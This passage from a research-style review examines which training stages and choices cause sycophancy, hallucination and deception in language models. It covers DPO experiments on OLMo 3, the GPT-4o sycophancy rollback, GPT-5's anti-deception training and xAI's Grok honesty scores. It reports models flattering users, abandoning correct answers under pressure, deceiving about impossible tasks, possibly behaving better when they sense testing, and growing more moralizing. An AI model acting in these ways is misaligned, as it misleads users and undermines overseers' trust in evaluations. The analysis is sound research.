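| Agreement with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
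| Extra abandonment of a planted moral verdict | 54 points | – | – | below the base, by about 15 points at most |

In this table, OLMo 3's social sycophancy rises most at SFT, its sycophancy under bare challenges at DPO, and its sycophancy on opinions at RLVR. The stage that appears most responsible therefore depends on which type of sycophancy is measured.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the user says. The user may make a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again.", or may name a wrong answer. When the challenge named a wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. Many of the SycEval objections in *Don't Blame The Preferences* also push a specific wrong answer, with invented evidence for it. Such a test could largely miss a change in how a model responds to bare challenges.

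The rise from 12% to 32% is an average over eleven phrasings of the challenge, and a different mix of phrasings would have produced a different figure. The DPO checkpoint's rate ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the phrasing, and its increase over the SFT checkpoint ranged from 0 to 49 percentage points.

The answer format differs too. Blank and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation. In SycEval the model can write several hundred words, so it can rework the problem and perhaps recover the right answer. Half of the SycEval objections also come before the model has answered, so the score combines deferring to the user with abandoning an earlier answer.

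The studies also start from different baselines. Blank and colleagues didn't test the base model, so their series begins at SFT and shows a rise. SycEval's series begins with a base model at 78.4%, so post-training as a whole looks like an improvement of about 10 points. That base score needs some caution because SycEval has no neutral reply for comparison.

The choice of questions also affects comparisons between training stages. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that all 49 of their checkpoints answered correctly. This keeps the questions the same at every stage, but it limits the test to fairly easy ones, since only 7% of the original set qualified. SycEval can count a lost correct answer only on questions that a checkpoint first gets right, and that set changes from stage to stage. If a later checkpoint solves harder problems but gives up those answers easily, its rate can rise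 even if it treats users the same way as before.

### Gap, push and flip

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* gives a way to separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how strongly a user's claim affects that answer. The researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and measure the probability it assigns to each option. They then repeat the question, preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B."

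Let a be the model's own answer and x the option that the claim names. The gap is the lead of a over x, measured in logarithms. Write p₀ for the probabilities without the claim and p for the probabilities with it:

gap before = ln p₀(a) − ln p₀(x)

gap after = ln p(a) − ln p(x)

push = gap before − gap after.

A flip occurs when x becomes the most probable option. This requires a push at least as large as the gap before the claim.

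The invented numbers below show why a flip rate alone can mislead. Both models correctly answer C, and the user suggests B.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| C and B without the claim | 60%, 20% | 95%, 2% |
| Gap before | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 47.5 = 3.86 |
| C and B with the claim | 30%, 50% | 78%, 20% |
| Gap after | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | ln 3.9 = 1.36 |
| Push | 1.61 | 2.50 |
| Flip | yes | no |

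The claim cut the odds of C over B by a factor of 5 in the base model and about 12 in the post-trained model. The post-trained model kept its answer only because it started with a much larger lead for C. It looks less sycophantic if we measure how often a model changes its answer, but more sycophantic if we measure how much the claim shifts its odds. An equally large lead for a wrong answer would also keep the model from changing it when the user was right.

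The researchers applied this to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each running from a base model to its released descendant. Post-training multiplied the top-ranked option's typical lead over the second by about 2 to 20, while accuracy changed much less on most tests. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim came with the question, although the claim generally shifted their preferences among the options at least as much.

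Every base model already showed deference, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept the order of the sources but changed the size of the differences. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Seeing a letter again evidently makes a model more likely to choose it, so part of the professor's effect isn't deference.

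Capitulation showed a different pattern when the user replied to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three base models mostly kept their correct answers, and the main exception was the answers Qwen2.5 held least firmly. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The evidence that base models largely lack this behaviour comes from only those three, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

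Capitulation also grew at different stages in different models. In OLMo 2 it rose from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and again in the final model. In Tülu 3 it was highest after SFT, and DPO lowered it. Both models went through the same sequence of stages, so the sequence can't explain the difference.

### Changing the preference data

Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 from its SFT checkpoint with different preference data to find out why capitulation rose at the DPO stage. Their study is therefore stronger evidence about causes than one that only measures published checkpoints.

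OLMo 3's preference data has two main parts, each with 125,000 pairs of responses. In one part, a method called delta learning uses a strong model, Qwen3-32B, to write every preferred response and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected response. In the other part, GPT-4.1 judges responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on the GPT-judged part alone raised capitulation from 12% to 21%. Training on the delta-learning part alone raised it to 35%, higher than the full mixture did. (The paper's appendix gives 38.1% for the same labels.)

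Of the two teacher models that wrote the delta-learning responses, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers on the same test and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%. Blank and colleagues propose that DPO passed this difference on to the student, the model being trained.

Their argument starts from the reward that DPO implicitly gives a response y:

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is its starting version, and β sets the strength of the training. If teacher C writes every preferred response and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)], the log of how much more likely C is than R to write y. Training then moves the model towards C and away from R in any way their responses differ. The researchers use ln(s_C/s_R) as a rough measure of the effect on sycophancy, where s is a teacher's capitulation rate. For the original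 teachers this is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1.

To test this, they reversed the labels so that the weak model's responses became the preferred ones. The student's capitulation rate fell from its initial 12% to 0.6%. The prompts, responses and objective were unchanged, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference from the 35% run.

They also trained 15 students with pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The table shows three pairs of teachers, each used in both directions, with rates from the appendix.

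| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Teachers' own rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |

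It is less certain which difference between the teachers matters. Larger teachers are often more sycophantic, so size and sycophancy are hard to separate. In the OLMo 2 pair, the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and the student capitulated more when that teacher's responses were preferred, as the proposal predicts. In the last pair, Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its responses gave the student nearly four times the rate. Over all 16 single-teacher pairs in the appendix, the log-ratio of the teachers' sizes fits the students' rates slightly better (R² of about 0.82) than the log-ratio of their sycophancy (about 0.77). These R² values are calculated from the published rates and the sizes in the models' names. The preference data clearly caused the rise, but some other property of stronger teachers may have contributed to it.

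The student with reversed labels isn't a good example of honesty either. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% at the SFT checkpoint to 39%, partly because it gave no readable answer to 21% of them. When the user named a wrong answer, it still deferred to the user 82% of the time.

Blank and colleagues also tested whether the preferred responses alone could produce the effect. They trained the SFT checkpoint further on only those responses from the full dataset, again using SFT. Capitulation rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised it to between 32% and 45%, although models trained with two of these methods often failed to give a readable answer. The contrast therefore seems to account for much of the effect, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched because the SFT run used five times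 DPO's learning rate.

DPO can also reduce capitulation, as in Tülu 3, where the official DPO stage lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same prompts, but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. DPO then raised the rate to 27.0%. They appear to have used OLMo 3's training settings for this run, so the responses may not be the only difference from the official one. Still, saying that "DPO made the model sycophantic" leaves out the preference data, which determined whether sycophancy rose or fell in these runs.

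### A signal spread across the data

Blank and colleagues found no sycophantic examples in the preference data, so a developer could not fix this problem by deleting them. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples have more than one turn, and only 11 contain a factual correction by the user. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the preferred one is simply better.

A model judge then checked whether the labels rewarded agreement in general. It marked about 6% of the preferred responses and 6% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred response only 10.6% of the time, so on their face the labels should train a model to correct its users.

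Automated filtering did little better. One method ranks pairs by comparing the internal activity each produces with the change in activity that DPO caused. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing as many as 60,000 barely changed capitulation. A second method selected the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. With OLMo 3's training settings, a student trained on those pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

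The amount of data mattered more than the choice of examples. The capitulation rate was 14% after training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs, 27% after 50,000, and 31% after 75,000, about the same as the official DPO checkpoint. Each pair seems to carry a small part of the difference between the teachers, so the effect grows with the number of pairs.

One argument in *Don't Blame The Preferences* relies on how much sycophancy a model saw in training, which is a poor guide to the effect of DPO because DPO trains on the difference between two responses. The paper identifies a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with a user, then scores training examples along it. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but OLMo 3 saw about 17 times as many SFT examples, so the paper infers that SFT gave it more exposure to sycophancy. The paper also reports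 that preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families, and this difference is closer to what DPO trains on.

The evidence for the direction is also weaker in OLMo 3 than in the other two models. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's internal activity raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.4. Subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points, so the direction has some connection with the behaviour.

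### Why "SFT accounts for 92%" does not follow

*Don't Blame The Preferences* carefully states its main result as the SFT checkpoint's score divided by the later checkpoint's. A ratio of 92% does not mean that SFT accounts for 92% of sycophancy, though the paper's conclusion about the main cause relies on a similar reading. On SycEval, OLMo 3's base model scored 78.4% and its DPO checkpoint 63.8%, so reading such ratios as shares would attribute 123% of the DPO checkpoint's sycophancy to pretraining and another 95% to SFT.

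The ratio also depends on the baseline. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint agreed 79.6% of the time and the final model 93.5%, a ratio of 85%. Subtracting a 50% baseline from both scores leaves 29.6 and 43.5 points and lowers the ratio to 68%.

A more basic problem is that a score after one stage doesn't show what the model would have been like without that stage. Suppose a developer could train all four versions in this invented example.

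| | Without preference optimization | With preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 20% | 55% |
| With SFT | 60% | 65% |

The published checkpoints would show sycophancy rates of 20% for the base model, 60% after SFT and 65% at the end of training. The rate after SFT is 92% of the final rate, and attributing each increase to the stage where it occurred gives 40 points to SFT and 5 to preference optimization. But if the developer had skipped SFT, the final rate would have been 55%, only 10 points lower.

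Reversing the order would change the credit again, with preference optimization adding the first 35 points and SFT the last 10. Averaging over the two orders gives SFT 25 points and preference optimization 20. This average is only a convention for dividing a total when the effects overlap, and it doesn't predict what any change to the recipe would do.

Open pipelines usually include models for only three of the four combinations of SFT and preference optimization, leaving out preference optimization without SFT. We can't determine from the published checkpoints whether the missing model's sycophancy rate would be 20% or 80%, so someone would have to train it to find out.

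In SmolLM3, the effect attributed to SFT depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. The model's SycEval sycophancy score was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after SFT. SFT therefore raised sycophancy by 28.9 points relative to the mid-training checkpoint, but left it 12.5 points below the base model.

The nine comparisons do show that these models were sycophantic before their own preference optimization began, so that stage wasn't necessary for the behaviour, and it didn't always make it worse. Preference optimization may still have had an indirect influence, as the paper acknowledges, because much of the SFT data came from other models that had already gone through it.

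### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Two checkpoints with the same average score can give in on different questions. Huang and Cai measured both the average and the pattern across questions for 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Because 504 of these come from pretraining, they provide a much more detailed record than one checkpoint per stage would.

Models usually reached their average level of yielding before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra abandonment after an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first published checkpoint. The median change from base to final model across 29 lineages was 11 points, with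 increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

The OLMo 3 result helps to explain why *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found little capitulation in base models. A "base model" may already have trained on instructions during mid-training, so the label doesn't mean the same thing in every pipeline. The tests also differ, because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it. A model may more readily give up a verdict it would never have reached than one of its own. Results also vary by subject. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, post-training lowered the measure on moral scenarios but raised it from 39 to 50 points on factual claims.

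The pattern across questions formed later in training. Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same 8B base model, but they responded differently to a scenario in which the narrator deliberately puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning the planted verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised Llama's only from 49% to 60%.

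Huang and Cai predicted how strongly pressure affects a released model on each of 240 questions. They started with an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, because answers to some questions are unstable even without it. They then added that checkpoint's responses to pressure and measured how much of the remaining prediction error this removed on held-out questions. For Tülu 3 8B, its own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of that error, compared with 19% for a sibling trained by another route.

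The 85% measures prediction, not preference optimization's share of the cause. That checkpoint is only one stage away from the released model, so the two would resemble each other whatever had shaped them. The sequence of checkpoints is more informative. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, pretraining checkpoints removed at most 15% of the error, the SFT checkpoint 53% and the DPO checkpoint 92%, so the pattern must have changed substantially during both SFT and DPO.

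Some OLMo 3 models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error, meaning that far more of its pattern remained. This is consistent with SFT and DPO rewriting the pattern, but the training routes also differ in data and length. Huang and Cai acknowledge that their method can locate changes but can't isolate what caused them.

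These results give another reason not to divide a final score among training stages. If a model yields on 60% of questions after SFT and 65% after DPO, the 65% may not include most of the original 60%. DPO could have stopped the model from yielding on some questions and made it yield on others, with a net increase of only five points.

### What carries over to closed models

The open pipelines can't identify the stage that made any closed model sycophantic, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish a checkpoint after each stage, and their recipes may not have the same stages in the same order. But the open results do show that some explanations are too vague. If DPO lowered capitulation in Tülu 3 and raised it in OLMo 3, then "preference training" can't explain a closed model's behaviour without details of the preference data.

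They also show that reading the preference data isn't enough to rule it out as a cause of sycophancy. A developer could honestly report that reviewers found no flattery in its preference pairs, and those pairs could still have doubled the capitulation rate. Knowing which models wrote the preferred and rejected responses would be more useful. If those models were available, outsiders could measure how often each capitulates. A large difference would make the preference data a plausible cause, though only a training run with other responses could confirm it.

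Outsiders can apply some of the measurements to closed models by testing bare challenges and named alternatives separately, before and after the model has answered. Gap and push are harder to measure because they require the probabilities of the answer options, which a commercial service may not return. Repeated sampling gives a rough substitute only when the model is unsure. If a model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, the gap could be anything from about 2 upwards, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a typical lead of nearly 6 in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. An outsider could therefore see that a claim failed to flip a firmly held answer, but not how close it came.

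A related open model is also a poor guide to which questions a closed model will give way on. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which pressure affected Tülu 3 70B most. A list of the same length from the model's own preference checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for one from a sibling model and 20% for random choice. For a closed model, only the developer can make the more accurate list, because outsiders don't have the preference checkpoint.

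Model size is probably a smaller obstacle to applying these findings to frontier models than the form of the tests. The main findings about gap and push held in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the pattern across questions was also specific to each training route at 70 billion, though Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 or 8 billion. Most of the tests on factual questions required an immediate one-letter answer, whereas many frontier models can reason at length before replying and may check their work as they do. None of the four studies tested a reward based on user feedback, like the one in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so they cannot estimate its effect.

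## How developers have explained changes in honesty

Developers' statements about honesty vary in how much they establish. Some report a result, such as a lower hallucination rate, while others describe a change the developer made to alter the behaviour. An ablation, which compares models trained with and without a change, would be stronger evidence than either. No published experiment has measured what a user-feedback reward did to GPT-4o, so the main evidence is the account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, a week after it updated the model.

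### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

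For updates like this one, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates the result. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings this way, since it had collected them for years.

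The claims in OpenAI's account differ in how firmly it states them and in what it published to support them.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI states it | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | As a fact | User feedback and internal monitoring, with no rates |
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | As a fact | OpenAI's own knowledge of its training |
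| Each change may have contributed once combined | "Early assessment", "may have" | None |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" | None |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" | A general remark that such feedback can favour agreeable replies |
| Memory can make sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect | No cases or figures |

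Simple arithmetic shows how a new reward could weaken an old one. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply earns more when

0.4w > 0.2(1 − w),

which means when w is above one third. One new signal with a weight of 0.2 would leave the candid reply ahead. Two such signals would have a combined weight of 0.4 and put the flattering reply ahead, so each could be harmless alone and harmful together. But OpenAI describes only one new reward signal, and it doesn't explain how memory or fresher data would have weakened the main one.

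### Why "beneficial individually" is weak evidence

OpenAI writes that each change had looked beneficial individually, but it also admits that it had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. A change that doubled sycophancy by itself could still have looked beneficial in tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore have caused most of the problem alone, although OpenAI's account seems to imply that the harm came from the combination of changes.

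OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Such tests can measure the effect of a whole update if they record the right outcome. OpenAI's tests recorded thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would presumably do well. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

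If OpenAI kept the model versions in which it had tested each change separately, it could have scored them for sycophancy after the rollback to show whether any single change was enough to cause the problem. The account of 2 May contains no such scores.

### What the rollback proves

The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole increased sycophancy. Sycophancy became noticeable when OpenAI released the update, and OpenAI reports more balanced responses after withdrawing it. A change in what users were asking about could explain this only if it began with the release and ended with the withdrawal.

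However, the rollback can't show which part of the update caused the sycophancy. The three changes could be combined in eight ways, including using none of them, but users saw only the model with none and the model with all three. The fresher data might have reduced sycophancy while the new reward increased it by more. Testing the other combinations would separate the effects of the three changes, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

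A change to the system prompt slightly complicates the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also adjusted the prompt for the version of GPT-4o that remained in production. Users who compared the Saturday of the update with the following Wednesday may therefore have seen the combined effects of older weights and a new prompt. OpenAI believed that the prompt edit had removed much of the harm before the rollback, but gave no figures. Even if the edit did reduce the harm, that wouldn't mean the old prompt had caused the problem. The same is true of xAI's edit to Grok 4's prompt.

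Later evidence has not settled which change was responsible. The GPT-5 card describes the incident without specifying how much the reward, memory or data each contributed. Jain and colleagues' experiment with user profiles makes it plausible that memory contributed, but they tested other models.

### The rise in hallucination from o1 to o3

In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1 and 33% for its successor o3 on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The last two rows below are calculated assuming that both rates are shares of all the questions.

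| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Hallucinated, per question attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The figures fit OpenAI's observation that o3 makes more claims overall. If o3 had attempted only as many questions as o1 and kept its own error rate per attempt, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions, which would remove 10 of the 17 percentage points between the models. The remaining 7 points could reflect poorer knowledge, or o3 attempting harder questions that o1 declined.

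This doesn't explain why o3 answers more often, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. The use of reinforcement learning can't explain the difference, because OpenAI used it to train both models to reason, but a change in its amount or rewards could. For o4-mini, OpenAI's explanation was that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more, but it offered no test of this.

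Outsiders can't easily check the PersonQA result. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the benchmark, and he doubted that the rise deserved dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, the o3 card reported hallucination rates of 44% for o1 and 51% for o3. Four months later, the GPT-5 card gave o3's rate as 46%. OpenAI warns in both cards that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The 5-point difference between the two o3 figures is most of the original 7-point gap between o1 and o3.

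### GPT-5 and training against sycophancy

For GPT-5, OpenAI said it took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in post-training. On a fixed set of test messages, the then-latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

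The reward was meant to reduce sycophancy, and GPT-5 scored as less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so it is reasonable to think the reward helped. How much it helped is unknown, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways and OpenAI published no score for a GPT-5 trained without the reward. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the same grader supplied the reward and scored the tests. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid phrases that the grader penalizes while remaining sycophantic in ways the grader doesn't detect.

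OpenAI cites both comparisons between released models and "internally controlled experiments" for safe-completions, its training method for giving the most helpful answer that safety rules allow. OpenAI mentions no controlled experiments in its section on sycophancy.

The evidence is somewhat better for another kind of honesty, admitting that a task can't be completed. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for saying so. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, some involved broken tools, and some lacked something essential, such as the image a user was asking about. OpenAI then measured how often the model's responses were deceptive in similar situations.

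| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Abstained when it should have (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The largest improvements came in tests that closely resemble the training tasks, while the score on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of unanswerable or poorly specified questions, improved by only 9 points. A general increase in ability would be less likely to produce this pattern, so the training is a more convincing cause. The pattern also suggests that the model may have learned to be honest mainly in the situations it practised. Shi and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable mathematics problems showed that rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can produce such improvements, and OpenAI has disclosed that it used a similar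 reward.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found less deception in GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as the comparison model across 24 test environments. However, in 14% of samples GPT-5 showed awareness that someone was testing its alignment, so Apollo couldn't rule out that it behaves better in tests than in use. The evaluation supports OpenAI's result but didn't test OpenAI's explanation for it.

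OpenAI writes that, to reduce hallucination, it trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to rely more accurately on its own knowledge. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, with browsing on, the share of factual claims containing errors was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. On SimpleQA without web access, the hallucination rate fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking. Better browsing can't fully explain this contrast, because gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on open-ended questions with browsing off. OpenAI had focused on open-ended questions in training, which may be why the improvement was largest there.

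### xAI's changing explanations for Grok

xAI uses MASK, a benchmark that first records a model's answer when it has an incentive to lie, then asks for its belief in a separate setting and counts how often the answer contradicts the belief. For sycophancy, it uses questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. These are its published rates for three releases.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, thinking | Grok 4.1, non-thinking | Grok 4.20, single agent |
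|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 46% | 27% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% | 4% |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) credits the system prompt for that model's scores. The company had added instructions to be honest, and it reports that they sharply reduced deception. Its figures come from the model with those instructions, and it gives none for the model without them.

With the next release, xAI moved from instructions to training. xAI writes in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training the model to be honest lowered its rate of lying, and that similar training lowered its sycophancy. Yet both rates were higher than Grok 4's. The statements may still be true, because Grok 4.1 could have been even less honest without the training. For example, if the thinking model would otherwise have lied on 60% of the questions, the training lowered its rate by 11 percentage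 points. xAI published no score for a version without the honesty training, so readers can't calculate the effect.

The change of method could explain some of the deterioration. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt but didn't say whether the prompt still told the model to be honest. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that greater empathy may also have made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiment makes this plausible, but xAI has not said whether it trained Grok 4.1 in a similar way. Gizmodo asked xAI for comment for *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* and received an automatic reply.

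Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, reports that Grok 4.1's hallucination rate was 4.22%, down from 12.09%, and attributes the improvement to post-training aimed at factual errors. The model card contains neither figure, and it is unclear which earlier model the 12.09% describes. If the figures are right, better or worse "honesty training" is too broad an explanation, because Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors but gave way to users more often.

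Grok 4.20's lower dishonesty rate has at least two possible causes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge undesirable behaviour during training and reducing the reward when it occurred. But it suggests that the lower rate is "possibly due to improved instruction-following". Grok 4.20 does appear to follow system prompts more closely than Grok 4, since its violation rate was 32% when the prompt encouraged misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Following prompts more closely could therefore make a model either more honest or more harmful, depending on the prompt.

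The comparison with Grok 4 may also be unreliable. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK but reported the same 43% for Grok 4 as before. It also changed its sycophancy measure from the relative change in accuracy to the share of answers that change, and again reported the same 7% for Grok 4. Either the new measures gave the same numbers by coincidence, or xAI reused results from the old tests. On a third measure, which compares replies to users with opposite beliefs, the rate barely improved, from 36% for Grok 4 to 35% for Grok 4.20.

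### Developers' statements in 2026

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports slightly higher rates of hallucination (1.7%, up from 0.98%), dishonesty (1.90%, up from 0.67%) and sycophancy (0.04%, up from 0.01%) than for Grok 4.5. xAI doesn't explain the increases, but it lists changes in training, including a longer supplementary stage, data from programmers' work in the code editor Cursor, and example responses written by Grok 4.5. Any of these might have contributed. Chance might have too, and it is hard to rule out because the card doesn't state how many questions the tests contained.

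The dishonesty rate of 1.90% is not directly comparable with Grok 4.20's 27%, because the two come from different tests. xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counted as lying. At least part of the 25-point drop therefore comes from the new scoring rule rather than from training.

In its June 2026 summary of tests of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that hallucination and sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or moralizing replies had become slightly more common. Training against sycophancy could produce both changes if it went too far, but the summary describes only the results, not their causes.

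Developers can also learn about causes by removing training. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model had become more vulnerable to prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a model. He thinks this is probably because Anthropic had removed some training in order to avoid dishonesty. If he is right, Anthropic had linked a particular part of its training to dishonesty. But the release bundled that removal with other changes, so a difference in honesty can't be attributed to the removal alone unless Anthropic also compared two versions that differed only in that training.

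### Better access and an interest in the answer

The next table classifies the OpenAI and xAI statements by the evidence that accompanied them.

| Model | Result on honesty | Intervention for honesty | Ablation for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Described without rates | Prompt edit and rollback | None |
| o3 | Worse than o1 on PersonQA | None described for hallucination | None |
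| GPT-5 | Better than GPT-4o and o3 | Rewards against sycophancy and deception | None |
| Grok 4 | Rates with the honesty prompt | Instructions in the system prompt | Claimed benefit, no figures |
| Grok 4.1 | Worse than Grok 4 | Training against lying and sycophancy | Claimed benefit, no figures |
| Grok 4.20 | Mostly better than Grok 4 | Penalties during training | None |
| Grok 4.6 | Slightly worse than Grok 4.5 | None described | None |

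OpenAI and xAI tended to credit improvements in honesty to deliberate changes. For example, Grok 4.20 corrected users' delusions more often, and xAI linked this to better training against sycophancy. The companies usually gave no cause when honesty got worse. They may not have known the cause, since developers plan improvements but discover new faults afterwards. Because their explanations mostly cover improvements, together they give a more favorable picture than the results do.

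A developer is still much better placed than anyone else to know the cause. It knows which rewards it used and how it weighted them, and it may have intermediate checkpoints and random samples of real conversations. Outsiders have little reason to doubt OpenAI's statement that the April update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the company knew this directly and gained no obvious advantage by admitting it.

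OpenAI's claim that several changes combined to cause the problem deserves more caution. It may well be correct, but it also spreads responsibility over several reasonable decisions instead of placing it on one bad reward. OpenAI also admitted that it had released the model despite its testers' doubts and without a specific test for sycophancy. Those admissions are more credible because they reflect badly on the company.

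xAI had a more specific interest in its MASK score. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company's criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50%, and Grok 4.1's thinking version scored 49%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the result can't establish that the underlying rate was below the limit. There is no evidence that xAI adjusted the figure, and publishing scores worse than its previous model's counts in its favour. But a company that needs a score below a certain level has a reason to prefer one version of a test over another, and outsiders could check that choice only if it published the questions, the grading rules and the individual answers.

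## The disclosures and ablations that would establish a cause

Outsiders would need information about xAI's training to tell which training choice produced its honesty scores, even if xAI published everything needed to check the scores. The table lists five things a developer could disclose and the strongest claim each supports.

| Disclosure | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The snapshot and settings tested | These two systems differ on this test |
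| A description of the training recipe | The developer made this training choice |
| Honesty scores for intermediate checkpoints | The behaviour changed during this stage |
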